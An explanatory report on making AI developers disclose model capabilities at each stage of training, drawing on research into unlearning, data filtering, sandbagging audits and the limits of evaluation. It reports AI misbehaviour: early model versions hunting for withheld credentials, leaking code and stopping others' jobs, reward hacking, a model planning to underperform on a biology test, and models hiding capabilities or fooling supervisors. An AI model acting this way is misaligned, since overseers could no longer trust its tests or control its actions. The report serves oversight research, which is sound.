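# Binding AI developers to disclose model capabilities throughout training

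## What would it mean to bind a developer to disclosure across training?

A company that trains a large AI model is the first to learn what the model can do. It learns this gradually, by testing the model over months of training. Some of the findings matter a great deal to people outside the company. For example, a model may be able to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have begun to ask for reports on such abilities, and companies have promised some, but much of the reporting is still tied to a model's release. Under disclosure across training, the company would tell an outside body what it has learned at each stage of the model's development.

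The company is the developer, and only it knows its test results and the model's history. The overseer is a regulator, government institute or auditor that acts on the reports and can restrict the model or penalise the developer. A training stage is a phase of the model's development, such as pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a later update. During each stage the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model behaves.

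### One model from pre-training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the US company Anthropic, is a useful example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes earlier versions of the model as well as the final one. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. For Mythos Preview, the collection combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic treats the exact mix as proprietary. During training, the company saw early indications that the model would have very strong general abilities, and it was worried enough to arrange, for the first time, a safety review before letting its own staff use a model widely.

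Fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. At this stage the developer also has a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, which customers don't get. If the finished model refuses an outsider's question about a dangerous virus, the outsider can't tell whether it could have answered, but a tester with the helpful-only version can. Testers also use prompting, tools or further training to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. In its biology tests, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools, let it reason at length, and rewrote prompts after studying its failures. Without such effort, tests can miss a latent ability, one that appears only with suitable prompting or training. Anthropic ran the automated biology tests on several checkpoints and published the highest score from each test,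 so only the company knows how the ability rose.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. At this stage the developer learns how the model behaves. Anthropic screened a significant fraction of the records from this stage and found some reward hacking, where the model earns the score without doing the task as intended. In a few episodes, it also found evidence inside the network that the model was reasoning about how a grader would judge its work, though none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic could not tell how the reward hacking would carry over to real use.

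Anthropic learned how risky the model was by using it. A 24-hour review, with about a dozen sets of tests running in parallel, found no coherent harmful goals, and on February 24, 2026 Anthropic opened an early version to its staff. A few dozen significant incidents followed. Early versions searched computer memory for login credentials that the company had withheld from them. One version published internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. Another was asked by a researcher to stop one test job and stopped everyone's similar jobs too. Anthropic admits that it had not known the level of risk when it first deployed these versions. It adjusted the training after the incidents, nearly all of which involved versions that no customer used.

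Someone who tested only the final checkpoint would have found a much better-behaved model and learned little about its predecessors. Even an honest report sent on February 24 would have missed the worst of what Anthropic later learned, so disclosure requires more than one report per model.

The system card came out on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Outside testers, some from government organisations, had examined the model by then. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, largely because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead, the company offered it to a limited group of partners for defensive work.

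### Release as a reporting date

*Under the Radar*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, uses "undisclosed model" for a model that has just finished training and that only the developer's staff know about and use. The institute estimates that in early 2026 top companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in capability. It does not explain how it reached this figure, which is best treated as rough. The lag exists because staff need weeks to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

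Some earlier lags were longer. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* counts about seven months between the end of GPT-4's pre-training and its release, and ten months in which OpenAI kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret. It argues that competition has since shortened the lag so much that company staff no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, since companies now give their strongest models to selected partners first. Both could be right, because competition pushes developers to release the models they plan to sell sooner, but not the ones they plan to keep for themselves.

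In August 2026, Anthropic described an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, its strongest released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used both models heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2. A duty to report only at release would not have applied to it. The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models. Executive Order 14409, the US government's voluntary testing scheme of June 2026, has the same limit because its access and testing provisions apply only to models that a developer plans to release.

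More cases like Model 2 seem likely. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One researcher described a company that never releases its large base model but sells cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs).

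Even a two-month delay in disclosure can matter, because an internal model helps to build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) therefore places internal use "upstream" of anything the public sees. By the release date, an undisclosed model may have written code and generated training data for its successor. A dangerous ability may also carry over directly. Persistence is the probability that a capability present at one checkpoint is still present at the next, whether visible or latent. The higher the persistence, the longer one early failure to disclose leaves an overseer unaware of the capability.

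### What a disclosure could contain

Two lists cover different parts of a model's life. For the time before training starts, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes eight items:

- the expected start and end dates of training
- the expected amount of computation
- a description of the pre-training data, including any biological sequences in it
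- the expected capability level, and whether it comes near a risk threshold
- the plan for monitoring capabilities and risks during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing clusters
- the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures
- the teams that will test the model, with their resources and the time they will have

An overseer can check several of the disclosed items against one another. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between a model's performance and the amount of computation and data used to train it. If a developer announces a huge training run but forecasts a model with modest performance, the overseer has reason to ask more questions.

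Belfield also considers what a developer might fear from disclosing each item. Dates and computation give rivals hints about release plans and costs. Descriptions of data can expose a commercial advantage or supply evidence for copyright suits. Security details help attackers. The list of testing teams is the only item he finds hardly any reason to keep secret, since companies publish it after training anyway.

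*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information about models already in use inside the company into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what to report | Reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; share of internal computing that goes to internal models; differences from public models | Reveals research strategy; may spur rivals to race |
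| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals working methods; high autonomy invites scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Shows attackers where the safeguards are weak |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Damages the reputation of a developer with poor procedures |

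Under this proposal, developers would report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The first trigger matters more because models can move quickly from internal use to publication. Mythos Preview went from internal use to a published system card in 42 days, and a purely quarterly schedule could have missed that whole period.

Neither list covers a checkpoint that the developer has tested but not yet put to use, although its test results may be the earliest hard evidence of a dangerous capability. Belfield's items are forecasts and plans, which a developer can report truthfully and still get wrong. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed once it does privileged work, such as AI research or the generation of training data. The America First Policy Institute comes closer to covering such a checkpoint. It proposes that any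 system matching or exceeding the company's own best on a set of classified government tests should be subject to disclosure, whatever its stage of development.

Belfield, like Charnock and colleagues, responds to the commercial and security worries by proposing that developers publish a summary and send the sensitive details to a government or a trusted evaluator. This addresses the worries about rivals and hackers but does little to ease a developer's fear of the overseer itself. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reports cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. In discussing governance, they also warn that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely.

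### Disclosing, promising and being bound

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A mathematical weakness can be reported with verifiable evidence, meaning evidence the receiver can check, but the sender can still choose to withhold it. The announcement disclosed a fact about cryptography, but an overseer cannot infer from it what either company will report next time.

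A promise announces a disclosure policy, a rule fixed in advance about which findings the developer will report, to whom and when. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training" and to be open about how they did so. Under the text as Belfield quotes it, they need not publish details where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should then share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and each company decides what is appropriate.

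A developer is bound only when some arrangement prevents it from departing from the policy or penalises it for doing so. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment, which is a stricter use of the word than the Seoul companies' use. Law is the familiar way to create one. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute sets when developers must report, but it does not specify which facts about internal models the summaries must contain.

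### A numerical example

Developers are tempted to keep bad news quiet because they have reason to expect that it will bring restrictions. After the cryptography findings, the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend that line of research, according to a New York Times account cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

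Suppose a developer trains a model in two stages, and an overseer worries that the model may have one dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. Before the developer reports anything, the overseer puts the chance of this at 0.3. The overseer restricts the model if it puts the chance above 0.5, because it considers restricting a harmless model exactly as bad as leaving a dangerous one unrestricted. Each unrestricted stage is worth 10 to the developer, and each restricted stage is worth 0. The developer tests the model at the start of the first stage and learns whether it has the capability.

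If the test finds the capability and the developer reports it with verifiable evidence, the overseer's estimate rises from 0.3 to 1. The overseer then restricts both stages, and the developer gets 0. If the developer stays silent and the overseer does not treat the silence as evidence, the estimate stays at 0.3 and the developer gets 20. If the developer stays silent in the first stage and reports at the start of the second, it gets 10. A developer whose test finds nothing gets 20 whether or not it reports.

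The example assumes better tests than developers actually have. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete evaluations no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. The example is in tension with that view, since hiding the capability is worth 20 to the developer. A written record counts against that gain only if someone eventually discovers the concealment and penalizes the developer.

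Binding a developer to disclosure across training raises three questions. The first is whether the developer can commit to a disclosure policy before the first stage of training, so that it cannot easily drop the policy at the second stage. The second question is whether the developer will comply once it knows its test results. A policy is incentive-compatible if following it is the developer's best choice given what it privately knows. Making a policy incentive-compatible may require look-back liability, a penalty for an earlier concealment that applies whenever the overseer finds it, even at a later stage. The third question is what the overseer can enforce without the full training transcript, meaning the data, code, settings and checkpoints from which someone could replay the training run.

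## Do hidden capabilities survive from one checkpoint to the next?

An overseer can use an early test result to judge a later checkpoint only if the capability is likely to have lasted. A developer that finds a dangerous capability will usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, or try to train the capability away, and the model then scores lower on the next tests. The extra training may have removed the capability from the weights, or it may have stopped the model from displaying the capability but left it nearly intact.

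To tell whether training removed a capability or only suppressed it, researchers retrain the model briefly and watch how quickly the capability returns. A model that has lost the capability should relearn it about as slowly as a model that never had it. After most safety training, the capability returns quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over a model's abilities, which a little more fine-tuning on a relevant task can undo.

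### Unlearning, then relearning

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget chosen material and keep everything else. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights that anyone can download. They tested the model with WMDP-Cyber, a set of four-option questions on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, where guessing would score about 25%.

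Retraining might simply teach the model the answers again, so Xiao and colleagues had the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it only on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6%.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning (%) | Score after relearning (%) | Share of the lost score that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
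| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 76% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 18% |

RMU, a standard method, pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards a random pattern. It brought the score close to the level of random guessing, but the score then regained nine tenths of what it had lost. RMU also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1 to 52.8. MLP Breaking disturbs the layers that store most of a model's factual knowledge, and its effect was just as easy to reverse. CIR and MCU are refinements that narrow what the unlearning changes.

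According to Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, unlearned facts can return without being retaught because ordinary unlearning mostly damages concepts that those facts share with others. A model can stop answering "Paris" because it has lost the fact about France or because its representation of "capital" is damaged. When Sondej and Yang computed the update that unlearns the Paris fact, it disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the Paris fact itself. Retraining on related text repairs the shared concepts, which makes the original fact usable again.

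Xiao and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. A model's internal activity varies a great deal along a few directions, which many topics share, and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly moves the model along the shared directions. If σ² is the variance along a direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, the share of the change that relearning reverses is roughly

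1 − exp(−cσ²T).

By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula relies on a linear approximation of training, but it fits the measurements, in which recovery along the leading directions is often above 90%.

CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the shared directions. CIR filters them out of the signals that drive each update, and MCU leaves them out of the quantity that training is meant to change. MCU did little by itself, since the score still climbed from 28.8 to 53.9 when it was added to RMU. The strong result in the last row required both CIR and MCU.

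Even the resistant methods fail at some point. Across 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the model's general performance had worsened by 0.1%, but later forgetting was usually reversible. Xiao and colleagues' tests cast some doubt on that threshold. Their run of MLP Breaking with CIR kept general performance within about 0.1% of the original, yet the score still rose by 17 points after retraining.

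Resistance also depends on how hard the tester tries to recover the capability. The relearning test in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is deliberately small, with 50 documents, five passes through them and at most 500 training steps. A stronger attack would recover more from every model. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that beat seven others at forgetting in one comparison, yet a single pass of retraining on the forgotten material partly reversed the forgetting. In *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), an added training stage reduced recovery for every method it was combined with, but recovery still grew as the retraining data contained more of the target material. A developer continuing to train its own model can do far more training than any of these tests did.

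Models can regain unlearned habits as well as unlearned facts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that answered neutral questions correctly but endorsed falsehoods under pressure, for example when told to please the user. Their training cut the rate of such deception from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could restore most of it. The same ten steps were much less effective at producing deception on questions where the original model had stayed honest, which suggests that they were reviving an old habit. Simulating the ten-step attack during training could make a model more resistant to it, but also made the model worse at using legitimate instructions in its context.

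All of these experiments simulate an attacker, but a developer can also undo suppression by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A developer that suppresses a capability and then continues with unrelated training may therefore restore it, and will find out only if it repeats the test.

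### Capabilities that may never form

The main alternative is to keep the dangerous material out of pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats and just as well on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text had no effect on them.

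Retraining a model for ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50, assuming that someone has suitable data and the skill to use it. They also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. After pre-training without viral proteins, their largest model, with three billion weights, was clearly worse at predicting viral sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences closed the gap for between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be vastly higher to matter to a company that trains frontier models.

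Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

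How quickly a model relearns a subject shows how much knowledge unlearning left behind. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of removing biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. When the model had learned biology and then had it removed with RMU, an unlearning method, it needed 13 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an ordinary model. When biology was filtered out of the training data instead, the model needed 85 million tokens under a loose filter and 92 million under a strict one. The unlearned model thus relearned biology about seven times faster than the strictly filtered model.

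Shilov and colleagues' own method also took 92 million tokens to reverse. It reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject during training and sets that part to zero at the end. Until that last step, the developer has a checkpoint with the full capability and can keep a copy, but testing the finished model would reveal nothing about that copy.

Filtering can also be combined with active suppression during pre-training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, every 50 steps, used some of them to train the model away from predicting medical text. They counted the medical tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about one billion weights, a filtered model needed 0.10 million, a filtered model with RMU added afterwards needed 0.15 million, and the actively suppressed model needed 2.09 million. Active suppression raised the number of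 tokens needed to three times that of filtering alone in the smallest model and twenty times in the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the number used to pre-train the largest model. The counts are far below those of Shilov and colleagues, who used a different subject, corpus and target, so only comparisons within each experiment are very informative.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. A model that can search the web may therefore have a capability that its weights alone don't provide, and testing it without search would miss that capability.

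Filters also make mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, labelling errors, the internet's many languages and the difficulty of judging harm without context as obstacles to filtering. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from fragments quoted in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. It also notes that developers often don't say how much data they filtered when they publish descriptions of their models, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a capability could have formed.

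In *No Safe Dose* (2026), fine-tuning image generators on exclusively safe images raised the rate of unsafe output in every model tested, including by 9.4 percentage points in one whose pre-training pool contained no flagged images. A plausible reason is that the fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures in general. O'Brien and colleagues saw a different result with Wikipedia text. Perhaps a model lacks a missing fact until someone supplies it, but a capability that depends on general skill can grow as that skill improves. If so, filtering training data should be more effective at keeping a model from learning recipes than from learning to hack.

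### What a new model inherits

Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a "student" model can pick up a trait from its "teacher" through data with no visible connection to the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. For example, the experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They delete any output that refers to owls, even subtly, and fine-tune the student on the rest. If the student then favours owls more than a control student does, the trait has passed through the numbers.

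The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning an internal direction aligned with the one behind the teacher's bias. According to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), transfer can also occur between different models when the teacher's outputs cover many subjects. An overseer could therefore inspect a new model's training data, find nothing objectionable, and still miss something the model had inherited.

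These traits are preferences and biases, such as a taste for owls. None of the work cited here shows a dangerous skill, such as the ability to break into a network, passing through unrelated data. Some evidence suggests that distillation can leave a suppressed capability behind. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a new model from scratch on the outputs of one that had undergone unlearning. The new model did about as well as one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this experiment used models of at most 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of retraining. Still, it suggests that the starting weights matter a great deal. A company that sells models distilled from an unreleased one may pass on much less of a suppressed capability if it trains them from scratch than if it starts from the old weights.

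### Recovering a capability and proving that it was hidden

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The paper describes a contest between two teams over "sandbagging", a model's concealment of what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on at least one test, and three were benign. The other team had to say which models were sandbagging.

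The investigators had the models' weights and a weaker model they knew to be honest, but they did not know how their opponents had made the models and could not compare the five with one another. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and said they were confident that only one model was fit for deployment, but that model was one of the two that were sandbagging.

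In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to sixteen correct demonstrations per test. They now classified two of the five models correctly. Training exposed the concealing model they had trusted and made them less suspicious of one benign model. But they ran out of time to train the second concealing model on the one test where it underperformed. Their estimate of the chance that it was concealing capabilities fell from 93% to 49%, which turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

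Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the full performance of both concealing models, although the researchers confirmed this for the second model only after the contest. Others have recovered suppressed performance without retraining. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) reports success in 28 of 33 runs on models of seven to eight billion weights, with a median recovery of 96%, though the simplest technique failed on one type of concealment. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports partial recovery in four models of 20 to 70 billion weights.

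Proving concealment is harder, because benign models improve too. One gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test after seeing a single demonstration. Several began to play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, because their opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration showed them how to win. A gain can also overstate how much a model was hiding. The second concealing model's score rose by about 35 points after training, though it had been hiding only 13.

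A higher score after training therefore has at least three possible causes. The model may have been concealing the ability, the earlier tests may have failed to bring it out fully, or the training may have taught it something new. Testing on facts that the retraining left out, as Xiao and colleagues did, helps to rule out new learning, but it doesn't distinguish concealment from poor testing.

A model that hides a capability doesn't prove that its developer meant to hide it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake, for instance through shallow unlearning meant to remove a dangerous capability. An overseer that recovers a capability from a late checkpoint has good evidence that the model has it, but must still find out what the developer knew at the earlier stage. The final contest included only two concealing models, both built from the same base model,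 so its results can't give an error rate for real audits. Taylor and colleagues also caution that concealment built in deliberately may be easier to undo than concealment a model develops by itself.

### How high persistence is likely to be

These experiments support some rough judgements about persistence, but none measures it directly. They measure how much of a score was recovered or how much retraining the recovery took. Recovering 90% of a score does not mean there is a 90% probability that the capability is present.

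Persistence is probably high when a later checkpoint is trained from an earlier one and the training in between only taught refusals or used an ordinary unlearning method. Training on other subjects doesn't seem to erase much either. When Maiwald and colleagues taught their filtered protein models about viruses, performance on non-viral proteins fell by less than a tenth of the gain on viral ones. In the numerical example, a developer that finds the network-breaking capability in the first stage and then fine-tunes the same model should expect to still have it in the second stage, so staying silent about it early can keep benefiting the developer. A persistence value of 0.9 would be a reasonable assumption for that case.

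Persistence should be much lower when the developer starts again from filtered data or trains a new model from scratch on a suppressed model's outputs. The most resistant unlearning methods fall somewhere in between. But a low score is reassuring only about the checkpoint tested. If the next stage of training includes the missing material, the capability can appear for the price of a restaurant meal, and an overseer relying on the earlier result would have outdated information.

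The largest gap in the evidence concerns the models that matter most, because none of the work cited here measures whether hidden capabilities persist across successive checkpoints of a production model. The filtering experiments use models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and the relearning experiments use models with up to 32 billion. Most of these experiments test knowledge with written questions, but breaking into a well-defended network takes a long chain of actions, a skill that reinforcement learning may strengthen late in training. Developers could measure persistence in production models with results they already have, such as Anthropic's largely unpublished biology scores for the separate checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

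## Would a developer disclose without being bound to?

The economic argument that developers need not be bound to disclose works for some products but poorly for AI capabilities. It holds that developers with harmless models will want to prove they are harmless, so an overseer can assume the worst about any developer that stays silent, and developers no longer benefit from staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on developers being able to prove that their models are harmless, but proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder than proving that it has one.

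### How silence becomes bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards and demand a refund.

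A seller with 100 apples will label the box "100" to get the best price. Buyers can then infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 apples will want a label too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only the empty boxes have no label. Vague labels don't help the seller. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result in separate papers in 1981. Grossman found that it holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never come back, who has the most to gain from misleading them.

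The numerical example has only two kinds of model: safe ones and ones with the network-breaking capability. If every developer with a safe model proves that it is safe, the overseer concludes that a silent developer's model has the capability. It raises its probability estimate from 0.3 to 1 and restricts the model. Silence is then worth 0 to the developer instead of 20, so the developer may as well report. The overseer therefore doesn't need a disclosure law as long as lying is illegal.

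### What the argument assumes

Unravelling depends on several conditions:

- The overseer can detect a false statement.
- It knows that the developer has the information.
- It is aware of the danger and suspicious of silence.
- It treats the developer a little better whenever the news is a little better.
- Disclosure costs the developer nothing.
- A developer with good news can prove it.

The condition on lying is the easiest to meet. If a developer reports that a model broke into a test network, an overseer with access to the same checkpoint can check the report by rerunning the test.

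A bigger problem is that an overseer may not know that a developer has run a particular test, or even that the model exists, whereas everyone knows that an apple seller has looked in the box. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling fails under this kind of uncertainty. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) summarises his result as saying that a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none, because a seller who truly has none can't prove it.

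An overseer also has to know what could be missing before it can suspect an omission. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) studied a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that its product could be harmful. The larger that group, the less likely the firm is to disclose. An overseer that had never considered that AI might discover weaknesses in cryptography would not have noticed if a developer's report left them out.

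An overseer who can only restrict a model or leave it alone also can't reward slightly better news. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show how a seller can exploit a buyer with only two options. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a buyer will take a product only if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75. A seller whose quality is above 0.5 proves only that it is above 0.5. The buyer then expects a quality of exactly 0.75, so she buys. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to be more precise, because the sale is already certain, and a seller with a quality of 0.6 makes a sale that would be lost if the buyer knew the exact quality.

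### Why safety is harder to prove than danger

The condition that fails most seriously for AI is that a developer can prove good news, in this case that its model lacks a dangerous capability. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the capability, or may have received a poor prompt, run out of time or failed on purpose.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful output should reassure an overseer. The calculation compares a model that produces harmful output at some rate with one that does so half as often, using a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a clean result should lower the overseer's probability that the model is the more harmful one from 0.3 to about 0.03. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result should lower it only to 0.25. If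 the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful output can't halve the odds that the model is the more harmful one.

Those figures concern how often a model does something, not whether it can. Kaur argues that when tests find no sign of a rare harm, this is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of it, however many prompts the tester uses. A success that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable. With a 1% false-alarm rate, such a success raises the estimated probability that the model has the capability from 0.3 to 0.98.

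Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones would narrow this gap. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then provides as much reassurance as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But this holds only if the procedure would have succeeded against a dangerous model, and a model that detects the test can make it fail.

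*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks there is an even chance that its coding assistant is malicious, and that a malicious one would sabotage 1% of tasks at random. After 1,000 tests without sabotage, the odds of malice are below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious assistant can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, the odds are still even. The paper compares this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and switched the cars to a cleaner mode.

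The same problem can affect capability tests. In one test, Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, read documentation saying that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning, which Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, it planned to give some wrong answers, but it then changed its mind and submitted the correct ones. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's view that a model could underperform on dangerous-capability tests by its own choice or because humans told it to. An overseer therefore has to consider the developer's honesty as well as the model's.

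Mahran (2026) proves a more general limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator can make can work out which answers would pass for a weaker model's, and give those. A weaker model can't imitate a stronger one in this way, because it has to answer two questions identically when it can't tell them apart. Behavioural tests can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction, but can't establish that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. Asking more questions won't expose an exact imitation, though an imperfect one may leave traces.

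Retraining gets around part of this limit, since it changes the model instead of only questioning it. In a study described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, researchers trained a model to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A second team, using only weaker models as supervisors, recovered 88–99% of the hidden performance by first training the model on the supervisors' answers and then applying reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to fool its supervisors. These methods are good at exposing a hidden ability but less useful for confirming that a model is hiding nothing. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues' investigators had the weights and still could not reliably tell the benign models from the concealing ones.

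A model can also score low without hiding anything. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that tests with a fixed computing budget can understate what AI agents can do. The length of the tasks leading models could finish doubled every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per attempt, and every 67 to 91 days with a lower budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, treats its own results as lower bounds for a similar reason. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the surrounding software for two models and less on the others.

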